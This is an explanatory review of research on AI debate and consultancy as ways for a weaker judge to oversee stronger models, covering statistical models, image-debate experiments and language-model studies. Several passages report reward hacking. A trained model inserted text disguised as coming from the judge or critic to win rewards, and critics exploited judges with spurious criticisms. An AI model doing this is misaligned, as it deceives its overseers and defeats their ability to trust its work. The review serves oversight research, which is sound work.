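Extra speeches sometimes did harm. Elasky and colleagues examined programming debates where both debaters thought the solution was correct and the judge rejected it only after reading the later speeches. In these cases, the judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors. This resembles the distraction in Roger's footnote, but the prompt may also have contributed, because it told the judge to check the solution independently and be suspicious of the proposer's defence. With a simpler prompt, full debate scored 0.847, the same as the opening-only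 version, though the improvement could be due to chance.

One-sided argument can distract a judge too. In all three mathematics pairings, letting the proposer defend its solution lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts by hand and found that, with their less capable models, full consultancy led judges to agree with wrong solutions much more often than debate or the solution alone did. On programming problems, adding a second consultant lowered the weakest judge's score from 0.694 to 0.638.

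Debate can look much more useful than it is when a comparison leaves out how well the judge does with the solution alone and no argument. With the gpt-oss models in mathematics, debate beats full consultancy by 6 points but is no better than the solution alone, so its lead comes from the harm done by the one-sided defence rather than from any help the critic provides. With the larger Qwen models, debate beats full consultancy by 15.5 points but the solution alone by only 5.

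The choice of score also matters. One commenter on the forum report objected that a balanced mix of verdicts raises F1 even if the verdicts are random. For the larger Qwen models on code, Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could explain about one point of the 14-point difference. On plain accuracy, which they also reported, debate beat full consultancy significantly in five of the eight pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. In the other three, the lead was at most 1.5 points and could be due to chance.

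### What the judge does with a criticism

Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps when it is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, and neither held in the other two. In all five pairings, the model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five pairings.

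A stronger judge gains less from the critic. When Elasky and colleagues gave the same programming transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the debaters, the score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 for full consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 for debate, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

Judges may also trust critics too much. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's opinion without checking it, although the questions that critics get wrong are probably also harder. Their transcript review found high rates of checking, but it counted checks only among correct verdicts. A judge could check carefully in those cases and still accept most of the critic's mistakes.

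The order of speeches might add to this deference, because the judge always saw the critic's speech after the proposer's. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debaters wrote each round simultaneously, because earlier work had found that letting one respond to the other within a round can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

The same commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, and that the procedure looks more like a grader with extra steps than debate. Neither model had been trained to beat the other, so these experiments do not show how useful replies would be between debaters trained to do so. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version is collaborative and plan to train models on both that version and the zero-sum game.

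## Advocates far more capable than the judge

In the noise model, each side's case gets one score, however capable the advocate is. But an advocate far more capable than the judge can think of many more arguments and better predict which ones the judge will like. In a debate both sides have this advantage, so it isn't obvious whether it helps or harms the judge.

### Capability as search

A simple way to model capability is to let an advocate draw N candidate arguments and show the judge the one that will score highest. Each candidate's score is an independent draw from the same bell curve as before, and a larger N means a more capable advocate.

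The best of 16 draws is on average 1.77σ above the mean. At x = 0.5, the best of 16 arguments for the wrong answer therefore scores about 1.27σ, well above the 0.5σ that a single argument for the correct answer typically scores. A frozen judge, which does not adapt its decision rule to the advocates it faces, still accepts every case that scores above zero. It accepts the cases of honest consultants practically always and those of dishonest ones 99.7% of the time, so its accuracy is 50.1%.

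In a debate, the search raises both scores by 1.77σ on average. The judge only compares the two scores, so this increase cancels out. The best of 16 scores also varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of about 0.54σ, while the average difference between the two sides is still 2ε. Debate accuracy therefore rises from 76.0% to 90.6%.

| Candidates per advocate (N) | Consultancy, old threshold | Consultancy, recalibrated judge | Debate |
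|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| 4 | 61.0% | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 50.1% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 64 | 50.0% | 87.7% | 94.3% |

The recalibrated judge has learned what scores to expect and, at N = 16, accepts only cases that score above about 1.68σ. Recalibrating recovers about 33 of the 40 points by which debate leads the frozen judge. The other 8 or so points come from hearing a second argument, and are close to the 6.9-point lead at N = 1. Most of the damage that capable consultants do in this model therefore comes from the frozen judge using the wrong threshold.

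To recalibrate, the judge must know N, the number of candidates the consultant draws. If the judge has set its threshold for N = 16 and the consultant draws 64, accuracy falls to 69.5%. A debate judge doesn't need to know N, as long as it is the same for both advocates.

Again, an open consultant that searches on both sides makes the same choice as the debate judge, so its selection accuracy would also be 90.6%.

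### When the best argument is a fluke

These results depend on the judge's noise following a bell curve, which makes extreme scores very rare. If a few arguments are instead wildly convincing by accident, for example because their text triggers some quirk of the judge, the noise is called heavy-tailed. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example.

With Cauchy noise scaled so that debate accuracy is again 76.0% at N = 1, accuracy falls to about 59% at N = 16 and 53% at N = 64. As each side searches more, both sides' best arguments are more likely to score well mainly because of noise, and the difference between their noise terms is then much larger than the advantage of being right. A recalibrated consultancy judge is right about 60% of the time at N = 16, so debate no longer has an advantage.

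Debate also needs the two sides to be about equally good at searching. At x = 0.5, if the honest side has only one argument, a dishonest side that can choose from four wins slightly more than half the time. When the honest side has 16 candidates, it still wins 72.9% of debates against a dishonest side with 64, which would need about 208, or 13 times as many as the honest side, to win half the time. With bell-curve noise, each additional candidate raises the best score by less than the previous one did, so the same ratio of candidates matters less when both sides have many.

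### A small debate about a large question

Searching for arguments makes a capable advocate more persuasive, but the original case for debate was that capable advocates can also do work the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, of which 95 are below 500. A debater who claims that there are 169 must overstate the count either below 500 or above it, and its opponent points to the half where the claim is false. The first debater then has to split that half again, and after about ten steps they disagree about a single number, such as whether 667 is prime. The judge has to check only that number and some addition.

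A judge questioning a lone consultant could also ask it to split the range, but would have to guess which half to pursue. If the consultant hides one false prime, a judge making ten random choices would find it about once in a thousand attempts.

In complexity theory, a judge with time only for quick checks can use one advocate to settle problems in the class NP, whose answers come with a short proof. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues stress that the comparison is only an analogy for debates with human judges.

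They also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only four pixels of each image. They trained it on randomly chosen pixels and then froze it. Two agents that could see the whole image each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge then decided which of the two digits was more likely.

With four random pixels, the judge identified 48.2% of digits. In debate, the honest agent won on 85.2% of images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest agent's win rate fell to 59.7%.

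The experiment showed that chosen pixels can help a judge far more than random ones. It had no consultancy condition, so it could not show whether the second agent was responsible for the improvement.

### Adding a consultant and a capability dial

In August 2026, researchers published a new version of the experiment that includes a consultant. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. They divided every image into 36 cells and showed the judge only four, which can be chosen in 58,905 ways.

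The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each dataset, for six datasets in all. Whitening removes the simplest differences between classes, so that a linear classifier does no better than chance and the judge has to recognize more complicated patterns.

An advocate that sees the whole image commits to a class. In consultancy, it also chooses all four cells. In debate, the advocate and an opponent choose two each, either both at once (two turns) or one at a time (four turns). Because the advocate chooses the class, these protocols correspond to open consultancy and open debate, and the main measure is selection accuracy.

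The agents play exact minimax against the frozen judge and are not trained models. A program examines every possible sequence of moves, and each agent makes the move that leaves it best off if the other replies perfectly. Any failure at full capability therefore comes from the protocol and the judge, not from an agent missing a better move.

The weaker agents are quantilizers, which rank their options and pick one at random from the top fraction q instead of always picking the best. A consultant with q = 1% would choose at random from roughly the best 589 selections of cells. At q = 100% the agent picks cells at random, and as q shrinks it approaches a perfect optimizer. No option is more than 1/q times as likely as under a purely random choice, so the expected harm from bad choices is also at most 1/q times as large.

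Even at zero capability, the advocate commits to the class that the judge finds most likely on average over all possible selections. On MNIST, this class is correct for 93.5% of digits, whereas the judge alone is right only 60.6% of the time when it sees one random selection.

### Results with a frozen judge

The judge was trained on random cells and then frozen, so it did not adapt to the agents. In the table, the first column of figures shows the judge's own accuracy with four random cells, and the other figures show selection accuracy.

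| Dataset | Judge, random cells | Zero capability | Consultancy, full capability | Debate, full capability (4 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

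As the consultant becomes more capable, consultancy's selection accuracy falls on every dataset, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate's accuracy changes much less, and at full capability it is 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than consultancy's.

But debate barely improves on the zero-capability average. At full capability, its accuracy ranges from 4.0 points below that average to 1.8 points above it. Even at the best capability level for each dataset, debate beats the average by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six datasets. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, a classifier that sees the whole image is 97.0% accurate, so debate misses most of the possible improvement.

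The bell-curve model does not predict the consultant's decline, because in that model search improves the accuracy of debate and open consultancy equally. The decline looks more like the heavy-tailed case. Among 58,905 selections, a few may make the judge extremely confident in a wrong class, and a perfect optimizer would find them.

Debate holds up better here than in the heavy-tailed model, probably because the two agents contribute to one selection of cells. An advocate cannot show its most misleading set of four cells if an opponent chooses half of them, whereas in the search model each side shows its best argument intact.

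Debate compares less favorably with consultancy on judge accuracy. When each protocol runs at the capability level that suits it best, with equally capable debaters, consultancy has higher judge accuracy on four of the six datasets. The researchers note that this comparison may be unfair to debate, because the opponent uses two of the four cells to try to lower the judge's confidence in the advocate's class. They suggest testing debate with three cells for the advocate and one for the opponent.

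### Unequal debaters

When the researchers also varied the two agents' capabilities separately, a stronger advocate raised judge accuracy. A stronger opponent lowered it, because the cells the opponent chose made the image harder to read. This happened even though a stronger opponent made the advocate's choice of class slightly more accurate on all six datasets with two turns and on five of the six with four.

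A user who will accept the advocate's answer should therefore prefer a strong opponent, while one who relies on the judge's verdict may prefer a weaker one. The judge was always most accurate when a nearly perfect advocate faced a much weaker opponent, which the researchers say is hardly a debate any more.

A stronger opponent helped only slightly, which also suggests that much of debate's protection may come simply from letting the advocate choose only half of the cells. Even an opponent that picks at random imposes that limit.

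### Training the judge

Irving and colleagues kept their judge frozen because training it together with the agents requires the correct answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them. The 2026 researchers accept that a trained judge is unrealistic for this reason, but argue that it helps to explain the results. If debate beats consultancy only when the judge is naive, the advantage may come from the judge's flaws rather than from the mechanism in the prime-number example.

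Each judge was trained on the evidence that its own protocol produced. At every step, the agents found their best play against the current judge, and the judge then adjusted its parameters slightly to favour the true class. Under every protocol, the agents now searched a sample of 1,296 possible plays instead of all of them.

The researchers compared three scoring rules for debate:

- Under the asymmetric rule, the opponent names no class and just tries to lower the judge's score for the advocate's class. Criticism costs nothing, so the judge may become too doubtful.
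- Under the symmetric rule, the opponent must also name a class before anyone reveals cells, and each side wants its own class to score higher. The opponent may name the same class as the advocate, in which case neither side cares which cells the judge sees.
- Under the last-commitment rule, the opponent names a class only after all four cells are visible. It still has to offer an alternative, but both sides have a reason to choose cells carefully.

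The problem with the symmetric rule was clear when the judge could not see which class the advocate had named. On MNIST, selection accuracy was 88.6–93.8%, but judge accuracy was about 58%, slightly worse than with random cells. The agents often agreed on the right digit and then revealed uninformative cells.

The table shows selection accuracy for the more realistic version, in which the judge also sees the classes the agents name. The shuffled controls use the same rules, but the judge sees the four chosen cells in random order and does not know which agent chose each one.

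| Protocol | MNIST | MNIST, shuffled control | Whitened Fashion-MNIST | Whitened Fashion-MNIST, shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | – | 75.5% | – |
| Asymmetric, 2 turns | 93.4% | 94.1% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| Symmetric, 2 turns | 94.0% | 93.3% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Last commitment, 2 turns | 94.1% | 93.8% | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| Asymmetric, 4 turns | 88.9% | 87.9% | 65.5% | 67.8% |
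| Symmetric, 4 turns | 88.3% | 88.1% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Last commitment, 4 turns | 88.8% | 87.6% | 66.8% | 66.0% |

No version of debate is meaningfully better than consultancy, and debate's largest lead in the table is 0.8 points. In a separate run on CIFAR-10, debate led by about one point, which the researchers judge could be due to chance. Debates with four turns do clearly worse than those with two, and the researchers found no good explanation.

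On whitened Fashion-MNIST, accuracy with a frozen judge was 50.6% under consultancy and 73.6% under debate. Training the judge raised accuracy under consultancy to 75.5%, a larger gain than adding an opponent had given. The two consultancy figures are not perfectly comparable, because the second consultant searched only a sample of selections and its judge had a different design. But the result resembles that of the recalibrated judge in the search model, which recovered most of the accuracy that consultancy had lost.

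Judge accuracy and selection accuracy were almost identical in these experiments because the judge had learned to believe the advocate nearly every time. It still disbelieved the advocate often enough that, on most images, the advocate would not gain by lying. The judge was about as accurate in the shuffled controls as in the real debates, so knowing who had chosen which cells helped it little.

When the judge could not see the advocate's class, the controls fell behind debate. With two turns and the asymmetric rule, judge accuracy on MNIST was 92.3% for debate and 87.0% for the shuffled control. With four turns the gap grew, with accuracies of 85.2% and 73.7%. Debate's advantage may not mean that the judge understood the adversarial game, since the judge could have used the information just to guess the advocate's digit.

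The judge's training target also matters. In another design, the researchers trained judges only to estimate whether the advocate's claim was correct. The judges' errors fell steadily during training, but for ten of the thirteen judges, selection accuracy dropped to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The judges could presumably predict that claims were wrong because the advocates had started making wrong claims. The researchers therefore advise training a judge to estimate the probability of each possible answer.

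### A brake on the advocate

The researchers conclude that in these experiments, debate works mostly as a regularizer, which stops an optimizer from going to extremes. The opponent prevents the advocate from reaching the rare selections that fool a frozen judge. Once training has removed most of the judge's weaknesses of this kind, the opponent has little left to prevent.

This is good evidence against assuming that debate's success with a frozen judge comes from the mechanism in the prime-number example. It is weaker evidence against the mechanism itself, because a dispute over four cells of an image may not divide into smaller ones. The researchers do not rule out that debate would help with larger judges or more complex tasks.

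They also point out that the zero-capability average is unusually strong on image data. Random cells usually favor the true class, whereas random lines from a book rarely help answer a question about its plot, and an average over them might even favor a wrong answer. On such questions, debate could do much better than the zero-capability average.

Another limitation is that the agents reveal evidence but make no arguments. A judge with unlimited computing power would not need arguments, because it could work out for itself what the evidence implies. Arguments may therefore matter most when the judge is limited by its ability to reason rather than by a lack of information.

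The researchers tried a minimal form of argument by letting the agents attach a one-bit signal to each cell. This made almost no difference to accuracy. The agents seemed to use the signals mainly to repeat the advocate's class, which the judge could already see.

### Language models that search for persuasive arguments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) put the search model into practice, using language models now more than two years old. An advocate wrote up to 32 versions of an argument about a QuALITY story, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. The judge had not read the story.

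As advocates became more persuasive, judge accuracy rose with debate and fell with consultancy. When GPT-4 Turbo played all the roles and each advocate chose from 16 versions of each argument, accuracy was 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy. A judge who heard no arguments was right 48% of the time. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy.

The search model explains how the two trends can occur together. At x = 0.5, a frozen judge believes 69% of honest consultants and 31% of dishonest ones when N = 1, and 99% and 77% when N = 4. Honest consultants soon have almost no room to improve, so further search mainly helps the dishonest ones. In debate, search makes the honest side's advantage more reliable. Khan and colleagues likewise found that their more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer.

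The GPT-4 Turbo judge also voted several times on the same transcript. The majority verdict was about four points more accurate than a single verdict in debate, but up to half a point less accurate in consultancy. Voting removes random variation between readings, but it cannot correct a threshold that is consistently too low. Its failure to help in consultancy suggests that many of the errors there were systematic.

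However, Khan and colleagues always measured debate accuracy with two copies of the same model, so the honest side was never outmatched. Developers had also trained these models to be helpful and honest, which may have made them unusually poor liars at first. Some of the decline in consultancy accuracy could come from the search undoing that training.

Michael and colleagues compared advocates of different ability more directly, using people and GPT-4. With human advocates, judges were 84% accurate in debate and 74% in consultancy. With GPT-4 advocates, they were 78% accurate in debate and 80% in consultancy, so debate's lead disappeared. If the people were the more capable advocates, judges' accuracy rose with advocate capability in debate and fell in consultancy.

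The main reason seems to be that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges reached the correct verdict in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of those where it argued for the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

The evidence for a trend is not strong. The samples ranged from 76 to 154 sessions per condition, and accuracy with AI advocates did not differ significantly from accuracy with human ones. GPT-4 also used evidence badly. In debate, 35% of the text it quoted was repeated, compared with 3% for people. The comparison between AI and human advocates therefore reflects the quality of the evidence they quoted as well as their persuasiveness.

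Michael and colleagues also found that in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had been unable to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. More capable advocates should make the first kind of error rarer and the second more common, although a more capable liar in debate might find new ways to win.

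### Training against a frozen judge

Choosing the best of 16 arguments is weaker optimization than training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model supplies the reward. Reward hacking means learning to get high rewards without doing the task well.

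In the single-player version, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded according to the judge's opinion of it. This resembles open consultancy, because the model chose its own answer. In debate, a second copy of the model criticized the solution before the judge voted, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

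With one player, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. The model learned to insert text made to look as if it came from the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With debate, accuracy peaked and stayed at that level.

Debate peaked slightly higher than the single player, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the single player and that result. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that debate stayed at its peak. Without correct answers, a developer would not know when to stop the single-player training.

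An opponent helped more when the judge was weaker. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the single-player model exploited the judge faster. Debate was more resistant to exploitation, and most resistant when the first player could answer the criticism. This extra turn did not help with the standard judge.

These results follow the pattern of the image experiments with a frozen judge, but they also show that a critic can exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but made subtle mistakes harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They report that in a concurrent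 study by Wells and others, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

One of their additional experiments is evidence against the idea that comparison alone cancels inflation. They showed the judge two solutions from the same model, with no critic, and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the single-player version. The judge compared two cases, as in the search model, but the model did not have to expose faults in either one and could still be rewarded for qualities other than correctness.

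Kenton and colleagues expect debate to work better than updating the judge during training at higher capability levels, but they did not compare the two. That comparison would be especially informative because training the judge removed nearly all of debate's lead in the image experiments.

### What capability-gap curves can show

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight depends on the capability gap. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to about 10 wins for every loss. Each model has a general rating and separate ratings for particular games, and they fitted curves to the results to show how well general capability translates into success at each game.

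One of their four games was debate, in which the judge tried to identify the correct side and the debaters counted as its opponents. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its general capability. The debaters' rating stayed almost flat as their capability rose, so more capable debaters did not make the judge's task harder. The results were similar on two other datasets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither side's rating changed much with capability.

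The flat line fits the idea that the advantages of two equally capable debaters cancel. The other three games are the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in computer code, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape. None of these is consultancy, so the curves cannot show whether a consultant's rating would rise with capability, as the search model predicts for a frozen judge.

Engels and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed through a chain of models, with each trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 general Elo points, they estimate a 51.7% chance of success with debate and 9.4–13.5% with the other games. If the debaters' line were exactly flat, splitting the gap into smaller steps would not help, because a slightly stronger debater would be as hard for the first judge to oversee as a much stronger one.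 The estimate would then depend almost entirely on the first judge's skill. A comparison with consultancy would require fitting the same curves to single advocates, using the same questions and judges.

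## Advocates who may show only true evidence

In some models, advocates cannot lie, but they can choose which facts to show, as the agents did in the image simulations. They can mislead the judge only by leaving something out, so a second advocate helps if it supplies what the first one omitted.

### A world made of features

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe a world as an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. A question asks about some function of these features, such as whether the first four all equal 1. A feature debate works like this:

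1. Two debaters, who can see every feature, each give an answer between 0 and 1.
2. They take turns revealing features until each has revealed N of them.
3. The judge, who knows how likely each possible world was at the start, updates on what they revealed and forms an estimate.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins. The error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

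Kovařík and Carey leave lying out of their model because an opponent could point out a lie, and the judge, who can check one feature per debate, could then penalize it. Their judge naively treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them strategically.

If the correct answer depends on at most N features, debate always reaches it, because either debater alone can reveal all of those features.

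With N + 1 relevant features, this guarantee fails completely. Suppose each side may reveal three features, and a claim is true only if four conditions hold. All four hold, but the judge initially thinks each is extremely unlikely. The honest debater reveals three of them, and the opponent reveals irrelevant features. The judge still thinks the fourth almost certainly fails, and rejects the claim. In Kovařík and Carey's version, the judge gives the last condition a probability of zero, so the error is 1, the largest possible.

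That is the worst case. For the average case, suppose that each of four features is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether an odd number of them equal 1. Knowing three of the features doesn't help the judge, because the fourth is equally likely to make the number odd or even. Either debater can keep the judge at 50% by revealing no features. This is true in every possible world, so the expected error is one half.

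A judge can also be confident and still learn nothing. Suppose the judge must decide whether the number of 1s among ten features is even or odd. Each feature had only a 1% chance of being 1, but all ten are. The judge starts out 91% confident that the number is even. The first revealed feature makes it 92% confident that the number is odd, and the second makes it 93% confident that it is even. Each further feature flips its answer again, so the judge sides with whoever spoke last.

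A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem with the correct answer. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves it. Some problems may take several turns to resolve. The guarantee still holds, but each side needs more turns because the problem and its solution count among the relevant features.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple test for such failures. If swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. The judge who keeps changing its mind would fail this test. But in the examples with four features, the judge reaches the same estimate in either order and the error is still very large, so passing the test does not show that a debate is good.

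### When each fact is separate evidence

Debate needs fewer disclosures if each feature is independent evidence about the answer, like replies from different people to a survey. The judge can then add up the evidence in log-odds, and each side's best strategy is to reveal its N strongest pieces. Speaking order doesn't matter. The error in the judge's final log-odds is the difference between the two sides' unrevealed evidence.

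Suppose the correct side has four pieces of evidence, which shift the log-odds in its favor by 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the wrong side has two, which shift them the other way by 3 and 1. The wrong side leads by 3 to 2 after one disclosure each and by 4 to 3 after two. The sides are tied at 4 after the third round, and the correct side wins by 5 to 4 in the fourth. One strong piece of evidence can therefore mislead the judge until the other side has had time to present several weaker ones.

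Kovařík and Carey point out that the judge can sometimes stop early if both sides present their strongest evidence first. For example, suppose the trailing side is 4 behind, has three turns left and has just revealed a piece worth 1. Its remaining pieces are worth at most 1 each, so it can gain at most 3 and cannot catch up.

### Seven facts and one advocate

Kovařík and Carey do not consider a single advocate, but a small example allows a comparison with debate. Of seven equally important facts about a question, four support the correct answer and three support the incorrect one. The judge knows the split is four to three but not which answer has more support.

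Suppose each advocate may show up to four facts. In debate, the correct side shows four and the other side can show only three, so a judge who counts them is always right. The guarantee for feature debates would require seven disclosures per side, because the answer depends on seven facts, but four are enough here to establish a majority.

With one advocate, a naive judge sees either four facts for the correct answer or three for the incorrect one. Three facts picked at random are four times as likely to all favor the correct answer as the incorrect one, so a naive judge who sees three facts for the incorrect answer is 80% confident in it. The judge therefore always accepts the advocate's answer, and is right half the time if a coin flip assigns the advocate's side.

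A sceptical judge knows that the advocate would show a fourth fact if it had one, so when the advocate doesn't, the judge infers that it has none. The judge accepts the answer only if it sees four facts, so it is always right and a second advocate cannot make it more accurate.

Letting the advocate choose its side, as in open consultancy, also helps. Even a naive judge would be 100% confident in the correct answer if the advocate defended it, and 80% confident in the incorrect answer if the advocate defended that instead. An advocate rewarded according to the judge's confidence would therefore defend the correct answer.

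If each advocate may show only three facts, both sides can show three. A judge who only counts facts then has to guess, regardless of whether it hears one advocate or two.

### What scepticism requires

A sceptical judge has to know how many facts to expect. It accepts every consultant if it thinks only five facts exist and requires three, and rejects every consultant if it thinks nine exist and requires five, so it is right half the time in both cases. A debate judge avoids this problem by comparing the two sides, as in the noise model.

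The sceptical judge also has to know that the advocate is well informed, since an honest advocate may fail to show the fourth fact because it never found it. Suppose each advocate has a 90% chance of knowing each fact on its own side, independently of the others. Then a judge who insists on four facts from one advocate is right 82.8% of the time. A debate judge who sides with whoever shows more facts, and guesses when they tie, is right 84.9% of the time. If the chance of knowing each fact is only 50%, accuracy is 59.4% with one advocate, even if the judge requires the best possible number of facts, and 63.7% with debate.

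Economists studied this trade-off long before anyone proposed AI debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider a decision maker who gets verifiable information from parties that want to influence the decision. They find that competition between the parties may be unnecessary for bringing out all the relevant information if the decision maker thinks strategically and knows which facts matter and what the parties want. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for strategic thinking and prior knowledge.

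As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe it, Milgrom and Roberts's result is that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Debate between two answers meets this condition because it is a zero-sum game in which one side always wants the truth known, whereas a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer does not. Even in debate, an honest advocate with too few disclosures may be unable to show what it wants the judge to know.

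### One speaker or two with the same number of facts

In the seven-fact example, the judge sees more facts in debate than in consultancy. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) removes this difference by allowing two disclosures, both from one speaker or one from each of two speakers. Five facts each support one of two outcomes, and the correct outcome is the one with more support. Speakers can show only facts that support their own side. The 32 possible combinations of facts have equal weight, and the judge announces in advance how it will decide.

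| Procedure | Combinations judged wrongly | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, judge accepts any two facts | 10 | 68.8% |
| One speaker, best rule | 4 | 87.5% |
| Two speakers at the same time, best rule | 5 | 84.4% |
| Two speakers in turn, best rule | 3 | 90.6% |

The best rule for one speaker divides the facts into two groups, 1–3 and 4–5, and requires both disclosed facts to come from the same group. A speaker with three supporting facts always has such a pair, while a speaker with only two often does not. Switching to this rule eliminates six errors. Adding a second speaker eliminates only one more if the second replies to the first, and adds one if both speak at the same time.

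When the speakers take turns, the judge can learn about a fact that nobody shows. Under one of the best rules, if the first speaker shows fact 1, the second can win only by showing fact 2. If the second shows anything else, the judge infers that fact 2 also supports the first speaker. If the first speaker shows fact 2, the second must reply with fact 3 or fact 5, and similar rules apply to the remaining facts. So a reply can lose even though the fact it reveals is just as important as the one it answers.

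Glazer and Rubinstein think that people already judge replies this way. They asked students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, after an opponent had shown that it had declined in Bangkok. The students could cite an improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of 38 students chose Manila, though nothing in the question made a nearby city more relevant. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. If people expect a reply about a nearby city, failing to give one suggests that the speaker has no good news from there.

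But the best debate rule is hard to state in everyday language. If the judge can distinguish only between Far Eastern cities and other cities, the best rule for debate with replies leads to seven errors, while requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group still leads to only four.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate in which the judge makes no errors and has to verify only one fact. The first speaker lists three facts that it claims are on its side, without proving any of them. The second speaker wins only if it can show that one of the three is on its own side. A single speaker can also settle the question without error, but it has to prove three facts. The second speaker therefore reduces the number of facts the judge has to verify but doesn't change the error rate.

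### Rules that reward having more to choose from

Even when both sides have enough facts to fill their time, the side with more facts has more choice over which ones to show, and the judge can use this. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have gone along with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite views know every historical case. One has 32 cases on their side and the other has 8, but the politician has time to check only 4 from each.

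Suppose the politician says that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some, so this rule helps the side with more evidence even though the length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages.

Heckett and Conitzer prove how well such rules can work, which depends on how many different submissions each side could make. There are 35,960 ways to pick four cases from 32 but only 70 to pick four from 8, a ratio of about 514 to 1.

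In the first version of Heckett and Conitzer's model, neither economist knows what the other can submit. The politician publishes a random ranking of every submission either economist could make, and whoever submits the higher-ranked one wins. The economist with fewer cases has the highest-ranked available submission with probability 70/(70 + 35,960), so the error is about 0.2%. The error shrinks roughly in proportion as the ratio of the larger number of submissions to the smaller grows. Heckett and Conitzer construct a case in which no rule can make it shrink faster.

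The politician can use a better rule if each side knows what the other can submit. The politician randomly marks a small share of the possible submissions, and a marked submission beats an unmarked one. For each pair of marked submissions, a coin flip decides in advance which side would win. Suppose the economist with fewer cases has one marked submission and the other has ten. The first economist can win only if all ten coin flips went their way, a probability of about 0.1%. As the ratio grows, the error now shrinks faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial. In the wage example, the politician can be right more than 99.99% of the time.

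Shared knowledge matters because the economist with more cases has to pick the submission that beats whatever the opponent will choose. Heckett and Conitzer also assume that the judge knows the possible scenarios and sticks to the announced rule. In the wage example, a full table of verdicts would have about 65 million rows and as many columns. Deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient for every large problem. The bounds show what debate can achieve with a well-designed rule, and ordinary judges may do much worse.

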